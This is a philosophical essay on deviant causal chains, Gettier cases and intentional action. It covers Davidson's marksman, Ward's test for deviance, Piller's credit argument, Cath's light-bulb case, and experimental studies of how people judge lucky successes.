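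This works well for the angel, whose intervention stands out far more than the archer's skill. It also works for the pigs, since anyone explaining how the man died would mention the stampede first. But which cause stands out depends on who is asking. Suppose two farmers know that this herd stampedes at every loud noise and want to know what set it off today. To them, the salient cause of the man's death may be the gunshot. They should still agree that the marksman did not kill him intentionally.

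The best-known objection is that a person's skill can be enough even when someone else's is more salient. Ward makes it with a basketball example, adapting Jennifer Lackey's objection to Greco's account of knowledge. Suppose a teammate's spectacular pass leaves you with an easy shot, and you score. The pass is the salient cause of the basket, but you made the shot skilfully and certainly intentionally. In Lackey's own example, a visitor to Chicago asks a passer-by for directions to the Sears Tower. The passer-by's knowledge of the city is the salient cause of the visitor's true belief, but the visitor now knows where the tower is.

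According to Turri, Greco answers that several people can share the credit. If a teammate in ice hockey takes out the whole defence and you merely tap the puck into the net, you still deserve credit for the goal. Your abilities need only be "appropriately involved". Turri finds this plausible but thinks it gives up Greco's solution to the Gettier problem, because it doesn't explain what appropriate involvement is. The marksman's abilities are also involved in the death, and saying that they aren't appropriately involved just restates the problem.

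Greco's 2012 version replaces salience with usefulness. Roughly, the ability must produce the success in a way that people can regularly exploit for the relevant practical purposes. That would exclude the pigs case, because nobody could make a practice of killing people by missing them near a herd. Ward objects that lightning also has a power to kill, and whether it manifests that power in a particular death does not seem to depend on anybody's purposes.

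His other objection is that every deviant chain of events also belongs to some broader type that people can exploit. The marksman's killing, for example, is a case of firing a gun at someone and thereby causing his death. That description leaves out the pigs, and the method it describes is useful. Greco would therefore need to say how detailed a description of the method should be when we ask whether it is useful.

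### Ward's test

Ward tries to say what makes one description of the route the right one, in a proposal that also appeared as the article *An attempt at a general solution to the problem of deviant causal chains* (2024). He takes an archer's skill to be a reliable disposition to hit bullseyes in a wide range of circumstances. The archer has this disposition because of traits such as her understanding of trajectories, her aim and her poise, which Ward calls its grounds. These traits make her reliable by enabling her to carry out steps in various types of causal chain that end in a bullseye. The non-deviant type is the one that best explains how these traits make her reliable, and a particular hit is skilful if it came about by a chain of that type.

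The best explanation of the archer's reliability has to be both broad and informative. A type of chain that includes an angel's help is not broad enough, because she is reliable in many places without angels. A type in which she merely aims, shoots and hits covers every case but isn't informative enough. A third type is more informative and still covers every case. She chooses an angle and a force that tend to result in a bullseye, she shoots with them, and the arrow follows the expected path. An arrow that an angel steers does not follow that path, so the hit is deviant.

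For intentional action, Ward starts from the disposition that comes with an intention. Applied to the marksman, his test works as follows:

1. *Find the disposition.* Nobody counts as intending to do something unless, in some range of circumstances, the intention disposes him to do it. The marksman's intention therefore disposes him to kill the man.
2. *Find its grounds.* These are features of his brain and body. Scientists would have to describe them, but they include whatever allows him to plan a shot, aim and pull the trigger.
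3. *Explain how the grounds give him the disposition.* One could say that they enable him to do things that lead to the death, but this isn't very informative. A better explanation is that they enable him to form a plan for killing the man and to carry it out.
4. *Make the explanation broad enough.* People often succeed without following their plans exactly, so the best explanation requires only that their actions roughly match the plan. If someone means to set off a bomb with his finger, but the finger slips and he presses the button with his palm, he has still set it off intentionally.
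5. *Compare what happened.* The marksman planned to kill the man by shooting him, but killed him by causing a stampede. This does not even roughly match his plan, so the chain is deviant and he did not kill the man intentionally.

The result resembles Armstrong's test and Mele and Moser's condition about following a plan. Ward aims to explain why the agent's plan matters, instead of simply adding it as a condition. The rough match follows from a principle that also applies to microwaves.

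The principle seems to exclude cases that we would not exclude by comparing what happened with the plan. In Di Nucci's example, an invisible superhero guides Ian's bullet exactly where Ian planned. An informative explanation of how people manage to shoot others would include the fact that the bullet flies on by itself after leaving the gun, which Ian's bullet did not do.

The principle also applies to basic deviance, where appealing to plans doesn't help because people don't plan how their intentions will move their muscles. Ward notes that voluntary movements depend on signals through the somatic nervous system. Nervous shaking comes from the sympathetic nervous system, which prepares the body for danger. The climber loosens his hold because he shakes, so the chain of events is not the type that best explains how people carry out their intentions.

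A harder case comes from David Pears. A gunman decides to shoot, but the nerve from his brain to his trigger finger has been severed. The electrical charge that builds up at the break attracts a bolt of lightning, which carries the signal on to the finger, and he fires. Here the intention directly starts the bodily process that moves the finger, so an account that requires only this would count the shot as intentional. Ward holds that it is not, and his test excludes it because people's ability to move their fingers does not usually depend on lightning. But Christopher Peacocke accepts, "with serious unease", that the gunman fires intentionally. This disagreement makes the case weak evidence for any account.

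### Which disposition?

Ward's test works only once we know which disposition to explain, and he admits that he can't say in general what range of circumstances that disposition must cover. This is a version of the generality problem, which critics raised against reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Any belief comes from many processes, such as seeing, seeing in poor light, or seeing a barn in poor light on a Tuesday. Some are reliable and others are not, so the reliabilist has to say which one counts. Similarly, an archer may be reliable indoors, on calm days, or when helpful angels are present.

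The verdict on the pigs depends on this choice. If we consider the marksman's disposition to kill the people he means to kill across a wide range of places and weather, its best explanation involves bullets hitting people. But suppose we consider only occasions when he shoots at a man standing near a nervous herd, on a hillside where strong gusts blow nearly every bullet off target. He may be disposed to kill on these occasions too, and the best explanation of that disposition is that his shots start stampedes. If this were the relevant disposition, the killing would be non-deviant and, on Ward's account, intentional.

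Ward answers that we can rely on our sense of how wide the range should be, even without a complete list of what belongs in it. He also argues that the generality problem is separate from the problem of deviance, because a belief can come from a process that is reliable in the right circumstances and still be a Gettier case. Such cases do show that solving the generality problem would not solve the problem of deviance. But Ward's solution to the problem of deviance still gives no definite answer until someone solves the generality problem.

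Shepherd faced a similar difficulty, since his account excludes the pigs only if we let the position and temper of the herd vary. Sosa's division of competence into skill, shape and situation doesn't remove it, because someone must still decide which situations are suitable for the skill. In archery, centuries of practice help to settle this, and archers know roughly which conditions a good archer should be able to handle. There is no comparable practice for killing people with a rifle near livestock. The wide range still seems the natural one, because marksmanship is an ability to hit things in many different places, and few marksmen rely on pigs to succeed. But if a detour became dependable enough to be part of how an agent generally succeeds, Ward would be inclined to accept that the agent acts intentionally.

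The choice of disposition also matters when an agent's plan is very simple. Gibbons's bomber, Bobby, planned only to blow up the house by pressing the button, and he did so, though only with the satellite's help. If we consider Bobby's general disposition to carry out his intentions, the best explanation of it is that he forms plans and roughly follows them. He followed this plan exactly, so Ward's test seems to imply that he blew up the house intentionally, contrary to what Gibbons says. If we instead consider his disposition to set off bombs with this remote control, the best explanation is that the device sends a signal that the bomb receives. The satellite is not part of that explanation, so the test would give the same verdict as Gibbons, that Bobby did not blow up the house intentionally.

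## The objection that action has no Gettier cases

Sosa compares Smith's belief to the archer's shot that one gust blows off course and a second blows back into the bullseye. The comparison helps only if an action can be flawed in the way Smith's belief is. Piller (2015) argues in *Practical philosophy and the Gettier Problem* that no action can be.

### Credit and attribution

Smith's belief is his own and it is true, but he earns no credit for getting the answer right. An action with the same flaw would be a success that the agent brought about but earned no credit for. Piller thinks there are no such successes. Sosa takes away the archer's credit by weakening the causal link between releasing the arrow and its hitting the bullseye. But that same link makes hitting the bullseye something the archer did. Sreejith (2026), in *Virtue Epistemology, Causal Connection, and Gettier Cases*, defends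 Sosa and quotes Piller's conclusion: "Undermining credibility via loosening the causal connection will, thus, always undermine attributability as well."

Piller supports this with three cases, the first taken from Duncan Pritchard. An arrow is flying towards the bullseye when a dog catches it, runs to the target and sticks it in the bullseye. The archer earns no credit, but he also doesn't hit the target, because the dog put the arrow there. Piller thinks the same is true in the case with the two gusts, though less obviously.

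In his next case, someone flicks a switch to turn on the light in their room. No wire runs from the switch to the light, but flicking the switch rings a bell in the warden's flat, which signals the warden to turn on the light. The light comes on, as the person intended, but it was the warden who turned it on.

Piller's last case has no helper like the dog or the warden, so it avoids the possible objection that the earlier cases work only because a helper takes over from the agent, which wind cannot do. Flicking the switch heats a device, which trips a second switch, which turns on the light. Piller holds that if the person deserves no credit for the light's being on, then turning it on was not his action either.

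A defender of Sosa could look for the flaw in a more basic action, such as releasing the arrow. The release is the archer's own action whatever the wind does afterwards, but he did it well and luck played no part in it. Piller points out that Smith's belief about Jones and Brown differs because it rests on the false belief that Jones owns a Ford.

The argument is stronger if we can explain why belief and action should differ here. Believing something does not normally make it true. Smith's belief is true however he came to hold it, so whether he deserves credit for its truth is a separate question. But success in action is usually an effect of what the agent does. The same causal connection has to make the success hers and earn her the credit for it, so it is natural to think that if the connection were missing, she would lose both.

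Piller accepts some comparisons between knowledge and action. He calls deviant causal chains the practical analogue of Gettier cases, and he agrees with the philosopher Arthur Danto that Gettier cases raise a problem about what knowledge is and deviant chains one about what action is. In his view, the result of a deviant chain is not an action at all, just as Smith's belief is not knowledge. In *Knowledge as Achievement*, an earlier paper on Greco, he concludes that the practical may still illuminate the theoretical. He objects only to the idea of an action that is the agent's own and yet succeeds by luck, in the way that a belief can be true by luck.

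### One process or two

Sreejith replies that Piller's cases have a different structure from Sosa's. He relies on the philosopher of science Wesley Salmon, who held that a causal process can carry a mark. Suppose a rotating spotlight at the centre of a round building sends a spot of light around the wall. If someone puts red glass in the beam, the light stays red from there to the wall. If someone puts red glass on the wall instead, the spot is red only while it crosses the glass. The beam is a causal process because it carries the mark. The moving spot is not, since its position at one moment does not cause its position at the next.

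According to Sreejith, the flight of the archer's arrow is a single process. The wind changes the arrow's direction twice, and the arrow keeps the second change until it hits the bullseye. But when the dog catches the arrow, the arrow's momentum falls to zero, and this change does not last, because the arrow moves again as soon as the dog runs. Sreejith concludes that one causal chain ends at the dog's mouth and another begins there. He treats the light in the same way, since a surge of voltage in the wire to the warden's bell would not reach the wire to the lamp, and a surge in the wire to the heating device would not pass beyond the device. So even if the agents in Piller's cases did not bring about their successes, the archer may still have hit the target.

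On this test, the pigs seem to be like the dog and the warden. The sound of the shot is a causal process that reaches the herd, but a change in its pitch would not carry over into the pigs' running, which is powered by their own energy. The stampede would therefore count as the start of a new chain. So even if Sreejith's defence works for the archer, it does not show that the marksman's success is like Smith's belief.

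However, the test does not seem to distinguish the gust case from the dog case. The first gust pushes the arrow off its path and the second reverses this change, just as the dog's running reverses the arrow's loss of momentum. If a change has to last only until something else alters it, both arrows pass the test. A scratch on the shaft would also last through the journey in the dog's mouth. And although Sreejith calls the two chains in the dog case unconnected, the dog could not have carried the arrow to the target if the archer had not shot it.

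Counting processes would also split ordinary actions into separate causal chains. Pulling a trigger releases a spring, and burning powder then drives the bullet. Most of the bullet's energy comes from the powder, and pulling harder will not make the bullet go faster. By Sreejith's reasoning about the heating device, the pull and the bullet's flight belong to different chains. Yet people who shoot their victims in the ordinary way certainly kill them. Salmon's criterion may distinguish causal processes from mere sequences well, but it does not determine what a person has done.

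It also does not show when she deserves credit. Greene, in *When Is a Belief True Because of Luck?*, describes an archer who shoots through a long tunnel with a fan on each side. He knows that each fan has a 10 per cent chance of coming on, and that if both do, their gusts will cancel out. He decides to shoot straight, which gives him an 82 per cent chance of hitting the target (81 per cent that neither fan comes on, plus 1 per cent that both do). If both fans come on and he hits the target, Greene thinks the hit is due to his skill. The arrow could follow the same path as in Sosa's example. In Greene's view, the difference is that this archer took the gusts into account, while Sosa's archer presumably assumed there would be none.

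Greene's main example is a poker hand. Annie Duke, an expert player, reads her opponent's behaviour correctly and calls his bet, with a better than 95 per cent chance of winning. Of the cards still to come, only the king of spades can beat her, and even then an ace would give her the win. The king appears, followed by an ace. Greene argues that she wins through skill, since this sequence was one of the many winning ones that made it right to call. The order of the two cards could not have changed whether she deserved to win.

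On this view, the dog's involvement counts against the archer because archery does not include dealing with dogs. In a competition where archers had to train dogs to catch arrows and carry them to the bullseye, the same sequence could be to the archer's credit. This seems a better explanation than counting causal processes, although it is not clear that the archer in the tunnel bases his shot on the possibility of two gusts, since he would shoot the same way if that possibility did not exist.

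Sreejith also complains that Piller speaks of "severing" the causal connection in some places and "loosening" it in others. If the connection were severed, the archer would have no influence on the result. If it were loosened because his shot was not enough by itself, nearly every action would be loosely connected to its result, since even striking a match produces a flame only with oxygen and a dry matchbox. Sreejith is right that neither word is precise, but Piller could instead say that the first gust would have made the arrow miss if the second had not brought it back, which Sreejith grants in a note. That claim also undermines Sreejith's suggestion that we can attribute the hit to the archer because his influence was sufficient for it.

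### Did the marksman kill the man?

A better reply is that an agent can do something without bringing it about in the right way to have done it intentionally. Chisholm's nervous nephew kills his uncle by driving wildly, and nobody would deny that he killed him. Susie annoys Joe by tapping on her cigarette box. A golfer can make a hole in one that she wanted to make, but Carter and Shepherd point out that even good golfers don't do this intentionally.

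The same seems true of the marksman. If a farmer fires into the air to scare birds, and the noise stampedes a herd of pigs that tramples a stranger, the farmer has killed the stranger by accident. The marksman's shot causes a death in the same way, and it would be strange if wanting his victim dead meant that he had not killed him. Davidson doubted only whether the marksman killed his victim intentionally.

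The pigs and the marksman can both have killed the victim, so Di Nucci's remark that the pigs killed him is no objection. If someone sets his dogs on an intruder and they kill the intruder, both the dogs and their owner have killed him. Even people who hesitate to say that the marksman killed the man would probably agree that he caused the death and is responsible for it in a way that a bystander is not.

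Piller's examples look stronger than this because of the verbs they use. "Hit" and "shoot dead" imply a good deal more than "kill" and "annoy" about how the result comes about. The marksman killed the man, but he did not shoot him dead. Similarly, Pritchard's archer did not hit the target, though he caused an arrow to end up in the bullseye. The heating device helps Piller less, since it seems natural to say that the person turned on the light through very odd wiring. If so, flicking the switch was his way of turning it on, and it is not obvious that he deserves less credit than anyone else who turns on a light.

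Piller could answer that he is talking about actions, and that an outcome an agent merely causes is not her action. But on Davidson's view, the killing is the same event as the firing under another description. The marksman fired intentionally, so the killing is his action even though he did not kill intentionally. If Piller instead counts a success as the agent's own only when she achieves it intentionally, it follows trivially that the marksman's success is not his own, but that would not show that his success differs from the truth of Smith's belief.

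According to Piller, Sosa had also changed his view in then-unpublished work. In the earlier version, an action is related to a good action of its kind as belief is related to knowledge. In the later version, trying to do something is related to doing it as believing is related to knowing. Piller says that his argument applies to both versions, but the later one seems less vulnerable to it. The counterpart of Smith's belief is now the marksman's attempt, which is his own doing wherever the bullet goes. Gettier's case does not require the truth of the belief to be Smith's doing, so it is unclear why the man's death should have to be the marksman's doing.

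### Where luck enters

Even if Piller's argument fails, Davidson's original story is a poor match for Gettier's, because its gunman's shot resembles a wild hunch that turns out to be true. Only the marksman's skilled shot corresponds to a justified belief.

Piller also asks whether failures can have the same structure. If a lack of skill always explained failure, while skill did not always explain success, Sosa would have to account for the asymmetry. The gunman's case suggests that there may be no asymmetry. Suppose he shoots badly, but in a gust that would have blown anyone's bullet wide. Then his lack of skill does not seem to explain why he missed, just as the marksman's skill does not explain why his victim died.

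The other limit concerns where the luck comes in. In the marksman's case, it comes in between the shot and its result. Linda Zagzebski describes a judge whose luck lies in his belief. Misleading evidence convinces him that a particular man is guilty, but by the time of sentencing someone has, unknown to him, replaced this man with the real culprit. The judge therefore sentences the right man, but his belief that he will punish the culprit by sentencing the man in front of him is true by luck. The sentence takes effect in the ordinary way, so the case involves no consequential deviance.

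Piller gives a similar example of a man with a false belief about where to watch football. He thinks the man's false belief explains why his success is inferior, and that we don't need the idea of competence to explain it. He holds that full credit goes with full knowledge, and connects this with Aristotle's view that ignorance changes how we should judge an action. Someone who did not know that she would cause harm, for example, is less to blame for it than someone who knew.

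This makes Piller's position more moderate than his claim that actions cannot have Gettier's flaw. The judge sentences the culprit partly by luck, which is very close to a success that is the agent's own but earns her less than full credit. Piller denies that philosophers can produce such a case by interfering with the route. He would also reverse Sosa's order of explanation. Sosa wants to explain why Smith lacks knowledge by saying that his success does not manifest competence. But if the judge's success is defective because he lacks knowledge, then competence may itself require knowing what one is doing, and Sosa could not use it to explain knowledge without circularity.

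A single case can involve both kinds of luck. Bobby, the bomber in Gibbons's example, was lucky in his belief because he was lucky in the route. The satellite's warning made the belief true. All of the judge's luck came before he spoke, because the culprit was already in the dock. Piller's argument about weakened causal links therefore does not apply to the judge, whose sentence reached the right man by exactly the link he expected.

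## Does a luckily true belief about the means spoil intentional success?

Like the judge who sentenced the right man, someone can have a luckily true belief about how to do something. Suppose a visitor has good reason to believe that a certain lever opens a gate, but her belief is true only by luck. She pulls the lever and the gate opens in the usual way. The Knowledge Hypothesis holds that knowledge of the means helps to explain intentional action, so on this view the luck in her belief is a reason to deny that she opened the gate intentionally. A theory that requires only a reliable route under her control gives no such reason.

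### Charlie and the light bulb

The best-known example comes from Cath (2014), in *Revisionary Intellectualism and Gettier*. Charlie has only ever seen light bulbs in their sockets and wants to learn how to change one. He finds clear, accurate instructions in a guide to everyday jobs and understands them perfectly. But the guide's disgruntled author had deliberately filled it with misleading instructions. In just one copy, a computer error at the printers replaced the entry on light bulbs with random text that by coincidence described the right method, and Charlie happened to read that copy.

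Charlie's belief about how to change a bulb is justified and true, but by the usual standards it is too lucky to be knowledge. Cath thinks that Charlie nevertheless knows how to change a bulb and could change one intentionally.

He defends this with a similar example from Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson. Bob learns to fly in a simulator, where his instructor is a malicious impostor who has fitted the controls with a randomising device. By chance, the simulator behaves just as it would have without the device, and the impostor is so incompetent that he gives all the right advice. Stanley and Williamson think there is a good sense in which Bob doesn't know how to fly. Cath compares him with Joe, who had a proper instructor and a sound simulator. In a real plane, Bob would succeed as often as Joe, avoiding the same obstacles and beginning each phase of the flight at the right time. If Joe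 flies intentionally, it is hard to see why Bob does not.

The comparison is persuasive because Bob's luck ends before he takes off. Kirley's man with a real gun in a country full of toy guns is in a similar position.

Cath and Pavese both accept that know-how goes with the ability to act intentionally, so on both views Charlie has both or neither. Pavese offers two reasons to distrust Cath's answer. The first, from Jack Marley-Payne, is that it sounds contradictory to say that Charlie knows how to fix a light bulb but doesn't know that he needs to unscrew it. The second is the case of a surgeon who by luck picks the one correct textbook out of hundreds and masters its instructions for a very difficult operation. We are less tempted to say that the surgeon now knows how to perform the operation.

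Neither reason seems to damage Cath's view much. The contradiction is a problem only for someone who says that Charlie knows how to change the bulb but lacks the corresponding factual knowledge. Cath once argued this way, but by 2014 he preferred to treat know-how as a practical kind of factual knowledge that can survive this sort of luck. He can therefore say that Charlie knows that he needs to unscrew the bulb. In the surgeon's case, reading is a poor way to learn a difficult operation, and we would hesitate to say that the textbook had taught the surgeon to operate even if a trusted colleague had recommended it. Pavese concludes only that intuitions about cases don't clearly favour either side, which is why she relies on her argument that know-how explains success.

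A defender of the Knowledge Hypothesis could also say that Charlie's ignorance does not last. When the old bulb comes out just as the book described, he gains evidence that the instructions are right, and by the time the new bulb lights up he probably knows the method. A weaker version of Pavese's view allows for this, because it says a person can know how to do something without already knowing the means, as long as she can come to know it when she tries. But this reply doesn't help with actions that are over before the agent learns anything. The visitor who pulls the lever gets no evidence until the gate opens, and it still seems natural to say that she opened it intentionally.

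### Luck before and after the belief

Cath explains the difference between Charlie and Gibbons's bomber, Bobby, by the stage at which each was lucky. Upstream luck is luck in coming to have a true belief about the means. Downstream luck is luck that a person still needs to succeed once she has that belief. Charlie had only upstream luck, because the method he read about works in a wide range of normal circumstances. Bobby also needed downstream luck, which Cath makes clear by supposing that his remote control transmits on the wrong frequency and would never have set off the bomb without the satellite.

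On safety, Cath concludes from this that what a person with know-how believes about the means could not easily have been false, but that she could easily have believed something else. Charlie might have read another copy of the guide and believed nonsense, but the method he came to believe in would still have worked.

Setiya allows more luck than this. He imagines trying to defuse a bomb without any idea what its coloured wires do. In desperation he disconnects the red one, and the timer stops. He thinks that he defused the bomb intentionally although he did not know how, because he at least knew how to cut the wire and thought that this might work. Stanley uses this example to argue that Bob could fly intentionally without knowing how. Cath replies that many philosophers would deny that Setiya defused the bomb intentionally, and that the two cases differ anyway. Bob has a justified, true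 belief about how to fly, whereas Setiya believes only that cutting the red wire might work. Someone can therefore agree with Cath about Charlie and disagree with Setiya about the bomb. (Ted Poston has also argued that know-how can survive the luck in Gettier cases, though his claim is about know-how, not intentional action.)

### Five experiments

Philosophers who reject the Knowledge Hypothesis often do so because they find it obvious that people can act intentionally on luckily true beliefs. Pavese and colleagues worried that such judgments might reflect the philosophers' own theories, so they put new cases to non-philosophers. They recruited native English-speaking Americans through the online platform Prolific.

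Each participant read one story, in either a lucky or a control version. On the same page, participants rated three statements from −50 (strongly disagree) to 50 (strongly agree), always in the same order. The statements were that the agent knew a relevant fact, that the agent knew how to do the thing in question, and that the agent did it intentionally.

The first study used three stories modelled on Gettier's. In one, Alvin wants to congratulate whichever colleague got a promotion. A trustworthy friend tells him it was Ed, and he seems to remember Ed's email address. He writes to "Our New Supervisor" at that address. In fact Susan got the promotion, and the address is hers. In the control version, Alvin correctly believes that Susan got the promotion and that the address is hers.

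In the second study, Alvin's company holds a lottery in which every employee must pick a number between one and a million, and the winner gets a cruise. Alvin hates cruises and wants to lose. In the lucky version he picks a number at random and loses. In the control version he knows that the chief executive has fixed the winning number, so he picks a different one.

The other studies used two stories. In one, a desert guide called Mary sees what looks like water to the north and leads her group there. The water is a mirage, but there happens to be a pool in that direction, too far away for her to have seen. In the other, a wartime spy called Silvia must send a radio signal at exactly four o'clock. She sends it when her clock shows four, but the clock had stopped at exactly four the day before. In the control versions, Mary really saw water and Silvia's clock was working. Pavese and colleagues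 then repeated the clock study with clearer wording.

The table gives the mean ratings, with the control version first and the lucky version second.

| Study | Participants | Knew the fact | Knew how | Did it intentionally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email and two similar stories | 478 | 33.41 / −13.64 | 39.96 / 3.78 | 43.06 / −9.82 |
| Unwanted lottery | 157 | 42.12 / 15.38 | 38.97 / −6.70 | 43.65 / 2.14 |
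| Desert mirage | 159 | 9.27 / −26.32 | 18.11 / −19.43 | 28.30 / −10.78 |
| Stopped clock | 157 | 39.51 / −12.15 | 44.39 / 40.34 | 44.24 / 13.88 |
| Stopped clock, reworded | 158 | 41.13 / −12.84 | 46.49 / 31.27 | 46.40 / 11.51 |

In every study, people were less willing to call the lucky success intentional, by 30 to 53 points on a 100-point scale. This is a problem for anyone who says that such luck obviously makes no difference. But people did not always deny that the agent acted intentionally. The mean rating was close to neutral in the lottery study and positive in both clock studies, even though participants clearly denied that Silvia knew it was four o'clock.

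Pavese and colleagues attribute the high ratings for Silvia's know-how to an ambiguity. "Silvia knows how to send the signal at exactly 4pm" can mean that she usually knows how, which is true of a spy with a generally reliable clock. When they reworded the statement to be about that Tuesday and that device, the rating in the lucky version fell from 40.34 to 31.27. They suggest that her general know-how might also have raised the ratings for "intentionally".

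This may be right, but it weakens their case. Whether Silvia sent the signal intentionally is a question about a single occasion. If people answer it partly by considering what she can usually do, they are judging her general competence, which is closer to what Sosa requires than to knowledge of the means. The average ratings also hide a lot of disagreement. In the reworded study, the "intentionally" ratings in the lucky version had a standard deviation of 40 points, so many participants must have given ratings well above or below the average.

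### What else differs between the versions

These experiments support the Knowledge Hypothesis only if the lucky and control versions differ in the agent's knowledge and not in something else that could explain the ratings. The two versions differ in other ways in every experiment.

In the email story, Alvin thinks he is writing to Ed. Participants may have taken "the person who got the promotion" to refer to Susan and denied that he emailed her intentionally, just as someone who flips a switch does not intentionally alert the burglar outside. If so, their answers had nothing to do with luck. Pavese and colleagues deny that the story involves a deviant causal chain, because nothing interferes with the email on its way. But the email reached someone other than the person Alvin meant to congratulate, and a similar mismatch between what the agent expected and what happened seemed to explain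 the verdicts on Susie and the marksman.

The lottery differs from Gettier's cases because Alvin's belief that he will lose is very well supported and his evidence for it is not misleading. Participants leaned towards saying that he knew he would lose, so a lack of that knowledge can hardly explain why they hesitated to call his loss intentional. They may have hesitated because he had almost no influence over the result. In the fixed lottery he could have won the cruise by picking the winning number, but in the fair lottery he could not have won even if he had wanted to, except by an extraordinary fluke. Mike also seemed to have almost no influence over the result of his dice roll.

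Mary's story is closer to Charlie's. The pool would have been there whenever she went north, so going north was a good way to find water, and the luck was in how she came to believe this. Participants nevertheless tended to deny that she brought the group to water intentionally. This is the best evidence in the experiments against Cath, but even in the control version, people barely agreed that Mary knew there was water to the north. Pavese and colleagues think the wording may have made her belief seem poorly supported, since participants read that she was heading nearly a mile away from the likeliest water source.

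The other weakness is that Mary presumably meant to take the group to the water she seemed to see, which did not exist. Pavese and colleagues consider a related objection, that her plan was to go to the water she had discovered. They reply that the story does not say Mary thinks she knows where the water is, and that it would be ad hoc to put such knowledge into her plan. But she can plan to reach the water she seems to see without claiming to know where water is, and she did not carry out that plan.

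The clock story seems to be the best test. Silvia meant to send the signal when the clock showed four, and she did. Pavese and colleagues call it ad hoc to insist that she meant to rely on a working clock, and point out that people often succeed intentionally even when not everything goes to plan. For example, someone who insults another person with a string of obscenities does so intentionally even if the victim misses a few of them.

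Yet Silvia's knowledge is still not the only thing that changes between the versions. If she had looked at the stopped clock ten minutes earlier, she would have sent the signal ten minutes too early. Her method would have failed at almost any other time, so theories that require a reliable route can also explain why people were less willing to call her success intentional. Cath can explain it too, because Silvia's belief that sending the signal now would be sending it at four could easily have been false.

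The wording of the lucky versions may also have discouraged participants from calling the success intentional, since the lottery, mirage and clock stories said that the agent succeeded "by pure luck" or "by incredible luck". This probably doesn't explain the whole effect, because the email story uses no such phrase and the study that included it had the largest effect.

To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give two agents the same reliable method and vary only how they learned it. According to Pavese and colleagues, two other teams have come close to doing this. Carter, Duncan Pritchard and Shepherd used a version of Charlie's story in which he happens to pick the only genuine manual from a shelf of fakes. Participants tended to say that Charlie knew how to change a bulb, but also that he knew that the method was correct, so it is unclear whether the story involves the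 kind of luck that rules out knowledge. The researchers also did not ask whether Charlie would change a bulb intentionally. Gonnerman, Mortensen and Robbins found that people attribute know-how more readily when someone has very good reasons for a true belief about the means than when she has very poor ones. So people seem to care how someone came by her belief, at least when they judge know-how, though a belief held for poor reasons is not a Gettier case.

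Without a direct test, the comparison between Bob and Joe seems the better guide to cases like Charlie's, because it holds the method and its reliability fixed. It suggests that a person can use a sound method intentionally even if they learned it by luck.

### The mediation analysis

Pavese and colleagues also used mediation analysis to try to show that judgments about knowledge explain judgments about intentional action. This method estimates how much of one variable's effect on another passes through variables in between. In their model, the version of the story affects whether participants think the agent knows the fact, which affects whether they think she knows how to do the action, which affects whether they think she acted intentionally.

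They found a statistically significant effect along this path in all four studies for which they report the analysis. Its size varied a great deal, as did that of the direct effect, which passes through neither knowledge judgment. The table gives each effect as a share of the total drop in "intentionally" ratings, calculated from their published figures. The rest of the drop comes from paths through only one of the two knowledge judgments.

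| Study | Through both knowledge judgments in turn | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|
| Email and two similar stories | 20% | 75% |
| Unwanted lottery | 36% | 26% |
| Desert mirage | 44% | 40% |
| Stopped clock, reworded | 23% | 73% |

In the study closest to Gettier's own cases, three quarters of the effect was direct, meaning that it did not pass through participants' judgments about knowledge, and the proportion was almost as high in the reworded clock study. Taken at face value, these figures mean that people in those studies were reluctant to say "intentionally" mostly for reasons other than the agent's lack of knowledge. But a single rating is an imperfect measure of what someone thinks about an agent's knowledge, and imperfect measurement usually makes the direct effect look larger than it is.

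The part of the effect that does pass through the knowledge judgments has a more basic problem. The analysis assumes that people first decide what the agent knows and then use this to decide whether she acted intentionally. But participants answered all the questions together after reading the story. If they noticed that the success was a fluke and lowered all three ratings, the analysis could give much the same figures. Pavese and colleagues repeated the email study with the questions in random order and found the same pattern. This makes it unlikely that the fixed order produced the result, but it doesn't show that one judgment caused another. To show that, researchers would have to change people's opinion of what the agent knows without changing anything else that affects their opinion of the success.

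Pavese and colleagues use this analysis only as supporting evidence. Their main argument is that no rival theory explains all the results. They say that the lottery story has no deviant causal chain, so deviance cannot be the general explanation. Silvia and Mary act according to plan, so a theory that appeals only to plans also fails. A theory that appeals to skill but does not treat skill as involving knowledge would not explain why luck also lowers ratings for know-how. They accept that such an argument is "rarely conclusive" and challenge their opponents to find another unified explanation.

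One possible explanation is that the agents in the control versions have a reliable method and some influence over the outcome, while those in the lucky versions lack at least one of these. Alvin's way of finding the right address and Silvia's way of telling the time are unreliable, and Alvin has no real influence over the fair lottery. This could also explain the know-how ratings if, as Setiya holds, knowing how to do something is just being able to do it intentionally. It fits Mary's story less well, because going north would reliably have taken her to the pool, though following mirages is not a reliable way to find water. Whether the explanation covers her case therefore depends on how we describe her method, a problem Shepherd and Ward also faced.

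Pavese and colleagues could reply that the agents lack control because they lack knowledge. That may be true of Silvia, who would have been able to send the signal on time if she had known the time. But then knowledge and control vary together in her story, so we can't learn from it which one people care about.

None of the stories contains an intervening event like the stampede. Pavese and colleagues chose them partly to avoid deviant causal chains, so the results do not directly show what people would say about the marksman, who did know that shooting was a way to kill.

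### Ignorance without luck

A different set of experiments tests the knowledge thesis that a person does something intentionally only if she knows that she is doing it. In *Intentional Action Without Knowledge*, Vekony, Mele and Rose (2020) tested the weaker claim that she must either know or be aware that she is doing it. If people reject the weaker claim, they must also reject the knowledge thesis.

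In the first experiment, 250 American adults each read one of five stories about skilled players. In one, Andy, who makes 92 per cent of his free throws, takes a shot while practising. As the ball leaves his hands, lightning cuts the power and thunder drowns out every other sound, so he cannot tell that the ball has gone in. Across the five stories, the mean rating on a scale from 1 to 7 was 2.38 for the statement that the player knew he was succeeding, 2.20 for the statement that he was aware of it, and 5.06 for the statement that he succeeded intentionally. The rating for "intentionally" was significantly above the midpoint of 4 in every story except the one about golf.

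Another 250 people read about habitual actions, such as one in which Suzy locks her front door while thinking about her day, then wonders whether she has locked it. The mean ratings were 3.32 for knowledge, 3.05 for awareness and 4.88 for "intentionally". Some participants evidently thought that Suzy knew or was aware of what she was doing. Among the 133 who denied both, the mean for "intentionally" was lower, at 4.38, but still significantly above the midpoint.

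A follower of Anscombe could object to Andy's story. The power fails only after the ball has left his hands, when he has already done his part, and practical knowledge doesn't depend on seeing the result. Participants who denied that Andy knew he was sinking the shot may have been thinking only of what he could see and hear. This objection is harder to make against Suzy's story, since she is unaware of what she is doing while she does it.

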